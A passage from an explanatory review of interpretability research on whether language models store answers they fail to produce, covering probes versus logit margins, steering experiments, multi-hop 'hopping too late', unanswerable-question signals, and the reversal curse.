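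In the experiment, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They also reached 81% without labels by setting the cut-off so that half the answers were YES.

Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. They moved the average margin almost exactly to the cut-off but left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they seem to have removed a bias toward YES more than they improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%.

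The probe's lead over the margin almost disappeared in larger models of the same family. Its figures in the table come from unrounded values.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
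| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers carry no information:

- Miscalibration: the margin ranks right and wrong cases well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Changing one number repairs most of the failure.
- Concealment: a probe ranks the cases well but the margin does not. The verdict is somewhere in the network, and only a method with access to hidden states can recover it.
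- Absence: neither the probe nor the margin does much better than guessing, so there is no sign of a verdict to recover.

On the logic task, the small model's failure was mainly miscalibration, with a little concealment. With this prompt, none of the 1,200 conclusions brought the margin below zero. The model is like a bathroom scale that reads 50 kilograms too high, which still ranks people correctly by weight but needs adjusting. The margin exists when the model picks its answer, so it is not a later judgment, but it would be odd to call it disregarded knowledge.

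The probe's 0.96 also overstates how well the model checked the logic, because some invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. A probe still reached 0.82 with the premises removed. The researchers built a second task in which the proposed answer alone doesn't show whether it is right. An ant starts at a fixed point on a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position is the right answer to another item, so right and wrong positions look alike. A probe that saw only the stated position scored 0.50.

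The small model answered YES to every item here too. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance (0.5), so there was little sign of a hidden verdict. This is reassuring about the method, because a probe that found a hidden verdict everywhere would be useless. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. Concealment was therefore larger here than on the logic task, and correcting the cut-off could not have fixed much of the failure.

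A new cut-off also cannot help when the ranking is reversed. When arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO, the model with 4 billion weights had a margin AUC of 0.03 under one prompt, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

### How much of Gekhman's gap a threshold could explain

A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman's result, because adding the same amount to the scores of two answers doesn't change which is higher. A model that classified every answer as correct could still have a perfect $K$ if it were slightly more confident in the right ones.

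Villuri and colleagues list a comparison with the logit margin among the steps that earlier work left out. Gekhman and colleagues had in effect made it. They computed P(True) from the raw scores of just two tokens, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", which gives

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B).$$

P(True) and the margin $z_A - z_B$ rank answers in the same order, because $\sigma$ always rises with the margin. Rounding could cause a small exception. If a strong bias toward A pushes most scores close to 1, two answers may round to the same score, and $K$ counts a tie as a failure.

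The 40% gap should therefore be compared with the probe's lead over the margin, not with the jump from 50% to 81%. In relative terms, that lead was about 9% for Villuri's smallest model and 1% for the largest. Gekhman and colleagues found 14% for a Llama model about the size of Villuri's largest, and far more for Gemma. The measures differ somewhat, and so do the tasks. A model can check a conclusion using only the premises in the prompt, but it has to recall the maker of an obscure bus from its weights, so Villuri's finding that concealment nearly vanishes by 8 billion parameters may not extend to factual recall.

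The more serious doubt is about the probe's training. Gekhman's probe learned from 2,000 labeled questions of the same four kinds as the test questions, though about other facts, while the output scores involved no such training. Labels can make a large difference. In Burns's study, a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time, and the one trained without them 71.2%.

If a model's P(True) is too high for famous names, it ranks some answers wrongly, which lowers $K$. A probe could learn from its labels to discount fame and so rank answers better, without any more information about who wrote which book. A fairer comparison would fit a small classifier to the three output scores, using the same 2,000 questions, and measure how much of the gap remained. Gekhman's definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three.

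The choice of training examples may also have helped the probe. The right answers were the models' most likely ones, kept only if they exactly matched the dataset's wording. The wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes unusual answers more common. The probe could have learned to prefer the dataset's way of writing names, which would favor the right answers that the researchers added by hand. But this preference would hardly rank the right name above every other well-formed name. A preference for likely text would even lower the score of an answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

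### What a probe can learn from its labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied their random-label check to probes that read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
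|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the network can learn almost any labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is artificial. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single label in the control, so the best strategy there is just to memorize each word's label.

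Memorization is a minor worry for studies like Gekhman's, which test a probe on facts it has not seen. The greater danger is that the probe relies on a pattern that holds in both the training and the test questions, such as right answers being longer. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well they can predict correctness without hidden states.

Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten surface features of the answer's text, such as its length and completeness. The classifier matched or beat the probes when tested on new forms of argument. For the model with 4 billion weights, the classifier's AUC was 0.95 under strict marking and the probe's was 0.82. These models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without looking inside the network. The wrong answers in Gekhman's study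 were mostly complete names, so surface features are less useful for detecting them. Names can still contain clues, because a French name is a better guess for the author of a book with a French title.

Larger text classifiers can find subtler patterns. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only classifiers came within a few points of a detector that uses internal signals, when both were trained and tested on the same kind of question. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes probes that detect more than wording. After training on statements that compare numbers, they judged Spanish-English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier using only the wording got 49%. Orgad and colleagues seldom observed such transfer between very different subjects.

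As a further control, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly, taking the states either from that model or from another model reading the same text. Overall, the other model's states worked about as well, since both models succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where only one model succeeded, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A probe applied before the answer, as in Orgad's test at the end of the question, may therefore mostly detect that the question is hard, with only a small part of what it detects being specific to the model.

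Some errors may leave no internal sign. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether its output is true. When a strong association from training leads to a wrong answer, the hidden states look much like those behind a correct one.

The advantage of labels is especially clear when researchers invent the categories. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, labeled requests to chatbots by whether they require outside information, some processing of it, or a change in the world. Probes on four open models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests, and the models did substantially worse when asked in words. But the probes had 1,600 labeled examples, while the models' prompts had four. The labels also follow conventions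 that a sensible reader might not guess. For example, "Find a hotel" counts only as a request to look something up, even if the user probably means to book a room. Part of what the probes learned may be these conventions.

### Supplying the first token

A simpler test for stored answers needs no trained probe. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, began the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. For *The Salt Ledger*, a tester might supply "Ruth" and see whether the model adds "Marsh". They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion weights and counted only answers at least two tokens long, so the cue was never the whole answer.

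This one token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. A plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy in checks on one model.

The cue itself contains information. A model that has stored only the names of some novelists could complete "Ruth" with a likely surname and sometimes be right. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong first tokens that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right ones more confidently, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer. But searching through possible beginnings without using the right answer helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong beginnings higher.

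This supports the part of Gekhman's claim that is hardest to establish with a probe, that the network stores some answers it does not produce. It also counts against the idea that the model knew the answer in those cases and disregarded it. A model that completes the right answer only after someone supplies its beginning, and otherwise favors another, is much like a person who needs the first syllable of a name to recall it. However, the models' own sampled reasoning also solved most of the errors that the cue corrected, so a model with room to reason might often have found the answer without the cue.

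### Information that may have no effect on the answer

Nearly all of these studies use small open models, because outsiders cannot save the hidden states of the leading commercial systems. Gekhman's three models have 7 to 9 billion weights, and Villuri's have at most 8 billion. The effect of model size varies between studies. In Villuri's experiment, the probe's lead over the margin shrank as models grew. In Park and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe gained 22 points on a model with 4 billion weights and still gained 14 points on one with 14 billion. Sok's cue corrected about the same share of errors, 40% to 50%, in all but the three weakest models. These results don't establish how much hidden knowledge a current frontier model has.

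Even a perfect probe with every control would not show whether the model used the information. Park and colleagues had one probe for the right option and another for the model's choice, and they compared the directions the two probes read in the hidden state. In the middle layers, these directions were typically 60 to 80 degrees apart. In the later layers, the angle approached 90 degrees, about what random directions would give. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the right option while the model's choice depends mostly on something else.

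That would explain how a model can contain the right answer and still choose another, but it doesn't show that the model ever relied on the directions the knowledge probe found. Park and colleagues then tested this more directly by changing the hidden states.

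## Experiments that alter the model's internal state

Changing hidden states while a model runs, as Park and colleagues did, can show whether the model is able to use what a probe finds. Researchers call this steering. In the simplest version, they add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state at one layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha d.$$

Here $d$ is a direction, for example the average hidden state for true sentences minus the average for false ones, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The later layers then process $h'_\ell$ as if the model had computed it. Researchers can also erase a direction or copy a hidden state from one place to another (patching).

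Suppose shifting the model's internal state toward "Marsh wrote *The Salt Ledger*" makes it answer "Marsh" to an open question. The later layers can then use that information when answering. If the shift has no effect, the information may play no part in the answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering the internal state together as a stronger test than either alone.

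A strong push in any direction disturbs the model and changes some answers, so the test needs to compare the chosen direction with random ones. It also needs to count the correct answers that become wrong, because a push toward one verdict may only shift the model's threshold for giving that verdict, which corrects some errors and introduces others.

### Steering toward true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block, of LLaMA-7B. The best probe classified proposed answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy. They reported a 40-point gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's own answers. However, guessing is much more likely to succeed on the probe's true-or-false task than on the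 model's task of answering the questions.

They then pushed the most accurate heads toward their average output for true answers, at every token. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score for answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger pushes made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often, which is true but uninformative. Such replies can't explain Alpaca's gain, because nearly all its true answers were also informative.

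In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the direction the probes had learned, and 42.3% with the difference between the averages for true and false answers. The best direction for reading a property may therefore not be the best one for changing behavior.

Changing the model's internal state in the same way for every question can't supply any particular answer, just as the word "Wait" couldn't in Tsui's experiments. By the test that Chen and colleagues applied to Codex, Alpaca was therefore capable of giving the additional true answers.

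That doesn't show that Alpaca had judged its original answers false. The benchmark tests misconceptions, so a general habit of doubting popular beliefs will often lead to the right answer, and a constant push could produce such a habit. Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Alpaca gave to ready-made answers. With the push, it ranked a true answer first on 31.9% of questions, up only from 27.8%. This ranking should have improved more if the push had mainly helped Alpaca use knowledge of which answer was true.

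### Medical hazards that a model did not flag

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested steering on errors that could harm someone. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short texts about patients. A panel of doctors judged that 144 of these described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 did not. The model replied in its own words, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the texts with hazards from those without, with an AUC of 0.982.

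The researchers tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labeled medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features, to set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of detected hazards. The other two applied almost the same method at neighboring layers, pushing the hidden state from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones.

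| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections spoiled | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 spoiled |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 spoiled |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 fixed, 7 spoiled |
| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None, for lack of computing time |

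The best steering result corrected 24% of the missed hazards but turned 6% of the correct detections into misses. That result has no random-direction control, but at strength 5, steering in the same direction produced a net gain of 10 correct cases while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters. At strength 1, steering did no better than a random direction. Some of the changes at that strength may also have come from different decoding methods, because the original replies were sampled at temperature 1 while the steered model always chose the highest-scoring token.

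Basu and colleagues report how steering changed the model's responses to the hazards but not to the 256 harmless texts. Steering moves the model toward states in which it raises an alarm, so one would expect it to fix misses and spoil few detections even if it made the model no more accurate. Without the number of new false alarms, readers can't rule out that steering only made the model raise alarms more often. The researchers also calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it.

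The marking program also missed some correct replies. The model often recommended urgent action in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the program's list of phrases didn't cover this. With a refined list, the share of detected hazards rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw doesn't bias the steering results, because the same program marked the replies with and without steering. But they also used the program's marks to choose which cases to average when computing the direction. Part of that direction may therefore represent the difference between "your doctor" and "the patient's doctor". If so, steering along it could change the wording of a reply without changing the model's assessment of the patient.

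### How large the medical gap is

Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% detection rate from the AUC of 98.2% and call the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. The gap shrinks to 25 points with the refined list of phrases. Both subtractions mix different kinds of quantity, because AUC measures how well a detector ranks hazards above other cases, while the detection rate is the share of hazards it flags. A detector that tosses a coin has an AUC of 50% and flags half the hazards, so it has no gap by this method. A detector that ranks every case perfectly but flags only the clearest tenth of the hazards has a gap of 90 points, which moving its cut-off would close.

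Basu and colleagues do not report the following comparisons, which are calculated here from the published counts. A yes-or-no verdict also has an AUC, which is the average of the share of hazards it flags and the share of harmless texts it does not flag. Qwen flagged 45.1% of the hazards and did not flag 84.4% of the harmless texts, so its AUC is 0.65. The probe's AUC is 33 points higher. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a difference of 26 points.

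The probe may also have had an unfair advantage. A doctor wrote half of the texts for the study, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance program.

| | Written by a doctor | Real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 132 | 12 |
| Harmless | 68 | 188 |

A probe that recognized only where a text came from, and called every doctor-written text a hazard, would be right in 320 of the 400 cases, or 80%. If one picks a hazard and a harmless text at random, the probability that the hazard is doctor-written and the harmless text is real is

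$$\frac{132}{144} \times \frac{188}{256} \approx 0.67.$$

In about 30% more of the pairs, both texts come from the same source, and these ties each count as half. Ranking by source alone therefore gives an AUC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues report the model's detection rates separately for the two sources, but the probe's results only for all 400 texts together. Using an average over all the tokens in the text, the probe already reached an AUC of 0.96 at the earliest layer. This suggests that much of what it detected was word choice rather than an assessment the model had worked out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites evidence that very accurate probes can exploit differences in task format.

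Still, the source of the texts can't explain the whole gap between the probe and the model's own verdicts. With an AUC of 0.982, the probe misranked roughly 680 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless text. Even if all of those errors were among the 8,976 pairs in which a doctor wrote both texts, the probe's AUC on those pairs would be 0.92, compared with only 0.57 for the model's verdicts on the same texts. The gap on the doctor-written texts is therefore at least 35 points, though the refined list of phrases would change it. The real messages are much weaker evidence, because the same worst case leaves the probe with an AUC of 0.70 and only 12 of the messages described hazards.

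So the model's hidden states probably contained considerably more information about hazards than its replies showed. The steering results don't establish why the replies lacked that information. The model may have assessed the danger correctly and then not acted on it, or the text may have contained clues that the probe learned to combine but the model did not.

### Facts that arrive too late

Researchers have a more specific explanation for failures on questions that combine two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collected such questions that a model failed even though it answered both parts correctly when asked each one separately. The study tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion weights.

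To find where a model identified John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", the researchers saved its hidden state at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt, which led the model to describe what the state represented. If the model wrote about Lennon, they concluded that the state contained his name. They found the intermediate name in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in the early layers. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later on average when the model failed. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, it first appeared around layer 9 when the model succeeded and around layer 12 when it failed.

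This matters because each layer has its own weights, and the text passes through the layers only once. Suppose the network can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 8 to 12. If it doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15, the computation has already passed the layers that store the fact about Ono.

Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching. They ran the question once, saved a hidden state from a later layer, and ran the question again with it inserted at an earlier layer. The early layers could then process the question with Lennon already identified. Depending on the model and the position in the text, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed.

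The inserted hidden state comes from the model's own processing of the same question, so the procedure doesn't supply any names. The network therefore had the information it needed to answer, but could not combine it in a single run. This fits inaccessible knowledge very well, without assuming that the model disregarded an answer it had already found.

The percentages overstate how reliable the repair is. A question counted as repaired if any combination of an earlier and a later layer worked, and a model with 32 layers has about 500 combinations. Some successes may be due to chance, and a researcher can't pick the combination that worked without already knowing the right answer. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better. If the model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, the name reenters the network at the first layer as ordinary text.

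Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that models work through the facts in order. They tested questions that combine up to four facts. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name, which appeared at layer 5.6. If each step had to wait for the one before, the final answer would not appear first. They propose that the early layers recall many facts that the question makes likely, possibly including the final answer, and that later layers select among them. On this account, back-patching works because it strengthens weak recall in the early layers, not because it gives the model more layers in which to use a late result.

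They found no such inversion on two-step questions, the only kind Biran and colleagues tested, so the original explanation may still be right for those. Both accounts attribute the failure to the model not accessing knowledge it has. Liu and colleagues examined questions that a model failed despite knowing every separate fact. They found that the early layers recalled the later facts too weakly, and that the final layers often did not bring out the answer.

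Research on looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times, supports the view that depth matters. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that, with one training method, each extra pass lengthened the longest chain of facts the model could follow, which reached 25 steps on the tenth pass. Ordinary models have also improved. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out its reasoning.

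### Signals that a question has no answer

Among these experiments, the best evidence that models disregard what they know comes from questions with no valid answer. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` causes an error because integers have no `startswith` method. Yet language models often give answers such as "0" and "True". In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) asked whether the models had failed to notice the problem or had noticed it and answered anyway.

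One study collected mathematics and programming questions, some answerable and some impossible, and saved each model's hidden state before it began to reply. A single direction in these states separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since the same method was much worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The timing is also better than in most probe studies, because the signal is present before the model replies, when the text contains no proposed answer.

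Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.087, which corresponds to about 85 degrees. This is close to a right angle, so the directions are nearly unrelated. Du and Hu conclude that models represent the impossibility but that this signal doesn't reach the refusal mechanism learned in training.

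That explanation is incomplete. Pointing out that a cotangent is undefined isn't refusing a request, and the models almost never used the language of refusal for impossible questions. A more relevant direction separates the impossible questions a model flagged as invalid from those it answered anyway. The signal had an average cosine of 0.40 with this direction, or an angle of about 66 degrees, so it is partly connected to whether the model objects.

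Steering showed that the connection is causal. When Du and Hu added the signal to models' internal states on answerable questions, the models began to treat those questions as invalid. When they subtracted it on impossible questions that a model had flagged, the model began to answer them. In Mistral 7B, these changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more frequent than with a random direction, in both subjects. On programming questions, the difference was 35 to 52 points for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B. Steering failed for Qwen3 14B on mathematics, and strong steering often produced garbled text in several models. Language models also helped label the replies, and Du and Hu did not check every label by hand.

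The subtraction is especially informative because it shows that models rely on this signal when they correctly object to a question. The signal is therefore present in time for the model to use it on the task at which it fails, whereas the information that a probe finds may just be left over from earlier processing.

It is still doubtful whether the signal was strong enough in the cases where the model failed. The cosine of 0.40 suggests that it was weaker on average when a model answered an impossible question than when it objected. Where steering worked well both ways, making a model object to a valid question took a push two to four times as strong as making it answer an impossible one. A model that failed may therefore have had only a faint sign of trouble. A researcher could settle this by comparing impossible questions the model answered with ones it objected to, choosing questions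 for which the signal was equally strong.

In their main steering tests, Du and Hu also didn't try the obvious repair of adding the signal on impossible questions that the model had answered. They did measure a reduction in such answers in a rougher test of 16 models, but they draw no conclusions about individual models from it. The result also doesn't extend easily to facts like the authorship of *The Salt Ledger*. Steering was much less effective when the researchers used questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer.

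### What a failed push leaves undecided

Steering may fail because the model can't use the information or because the researcher pushed in the wrong direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But when the researchers pushed the model's internal state along the average difference between the two kinds of question, the model made up more answers.

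A direction based on the output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot" produced refusals more effectively. The researchers then took a second direction, which detects invented names, and rotated it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. When steered with the result, the model declined to answer 60% of questions about plausible but invented facts, up from 13%, and wrongly declined only about one of 55 questions about real ones. Because the steering was the same for every question, the difference in refusals between invented and real facts must have come from information in the model. This is good evidence that the model could use that information, although the first attempt at steering had suggested the opposite.

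The experiment also found that two directions that each separated real from invented names almost perfectly were about 83 degrees apart. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a direction that detects a property and one that controls it doesn't predict whether steering will work. The 85-degree angle in Du and Hu's study is therefore weak evidence about what the models could do, and the study's steering results deserve more weight.

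Steering can fail even when the model can clearly answer the question. Ming Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B to medical exam questions that it got right in at least six of ten attempts. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved its accuracy. In the conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, so it was not too weak to have an effect. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the whole test by 7.4 points. A researcher relying on steering alone might have concluded that the knowledge was inaccessible.

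Liu also erased the direction associated with these failures. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference on average. The direction may therefore overlap with computation the model needs for right answers, so that a fixed shift along it does as much harm as good. A small trained network that adjusted each hidden state individually did slightly better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points.

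Even so, these failures aren't good evidence that the model knew better. Liu's probe distinguished them from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model began reasoning, did little better than chance, and most of the signal arose while the model was writing its reply.

Basu and colleagues suspect that their steering failed because later layers undid the changes they made with the autoencoder. Steering may also fail because the probe detects something that accompanies an error without causing it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted values in a model's working. Replacing those values cut the probe's detections from nearly all cases to about a third, but the model's accuracy did not improve in proportion.

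*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that it matters little whether a probe and the model's actions rely on different internal representations, because such a mismatch is one way a model fails to turn information into action. This is a reasonable way to describe a gap in performance. But only a model that reads the information and then does something else knew better, and this description groups it with a model that cannot read the information.

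A model's ability to use information may also change as it learns. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that steering models toward the answer a probe had decoded became more effective later in training. The result of a failed steering attempt therefore applies only to that stage of training, and a little more training might make the same information usable.

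## Training experiments on knowledge a model stores but cannot produce

To find out whether more training would have made a fact usable, researchers need to know what training the model has already had on it. This is nearly impossible for real facts, because even the developer can seldom say how often a fact appeared in trillions of tokens of text, or in what wording. Researchers therefore invent facts, such as details about a made-up person or disease. The model cannot have read about these before the experiment, so the researchers know every sentence it could have learned them from. They can also change those sentences and see whether a gap between recognition and generation opens or closes.

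### Biographies learned by heart

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers only on these biographies until the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", with answers, for half of the people and tested them on the other half.

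When each person had a single biography, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Larger models and more passes through the text, up to 1,350, did not help. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

To find where the models had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li ran the biographies through each model and trained probes to predict the employer from the hidden states at successive points. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, roughly what guessing would give, until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta", with no direct link from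 the person to the employer. With five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict all six details almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the person's name.

A question supplies only a person's name, and in a model trained on one biography per person, the hidden states then held almost no information about the answer that the model could have disregarded. The model could recite the biography, so the fact was in its weights, but the question did not bring it out. Fine-tuning on answers about 50,000 people brought out very little of this stored knowledge, so these models fail even the generous test of capability that OpenAI's researchers applied to Codex.

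Allen-Zhu and Li improved the model's answers about people without adding more text about them. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probes suggested that the celebrities' biographies had led the model to link everyone's details to their names.

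### The reversal curse

Training a model on varied wordings of a fact does not teach it to produce the fact in both directions if every wording uses the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings that all put the name first. Given a name, the model then produced the correct description half the time, but given a description, it never produced the right name. When the training sentences put the description first, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time but almost never produced the description from the name. After name-first training, a model given the description assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

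The same thing seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one correct answer in ten tries as a success. This comparison is less certain because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to decline questions about private individuals. However, models easily infer that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B".

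Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the training on six open chat models and added multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the range of the six models' scores on questions that described a person and asked for the name. The researchers scored free-form answers by their overlap with the correct answer.

| Order in the training sentences | Free answer | Multiple choice |
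|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

When the training text put the name first, the models recognized names they could not produce. Once an answer option puts "Daphne Barrington" in the prompt, a model can recall what it learned about her in the order it learned it, and match that to the question. The open question gave the model no name to start from, so recognizing the name was a later judgment based on a stored fact.

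When the training sentences put the description before the name, models could produce the name but chose among the options at about the rate of chance. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models usually started from one of the names on offer, although they had learned these facts starting from the description. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton. Failure to recognize an answer is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know it.

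In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn that "father of" and "son of" describe one relation from opposite sides and still fail when the names are reversed. Not learning this link had been one suspected cause of the failure. They trained models from scratch on invented families. A model that had read "A is the father of B" could say who A's son was, which keeps the names in their original order, but it did much worse when the question reversed the order. Training on both orders largely removed the problem, and diffusion models, which do not write from left to right, did not have it.

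Several remedies change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in a different way and raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. This result is evidence against the view that the failure is inherent in autoregressive models.

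Training that helps a model answer reversed questions may work by teaching it a second fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in blanked-out words. This helped with reversed questions only if the blanks sometimes covered the name those questions would ask for; otherwise, accuracy was 0%. In the models that improved, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe often couldn't distinguish such a pair from two facts that weren't reverses of each other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though a linear probe might have missed a nonlinear link. If they are right, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have no entry for the second question, and it would be wrong to call that answer stored but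 inaccessible.

### A fact that only one wording brings out

In other cases, the model has clearly stored the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. First, one copy read the capitals of invented countries only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other read the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Then both copies read identical statements about new countries. Both could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

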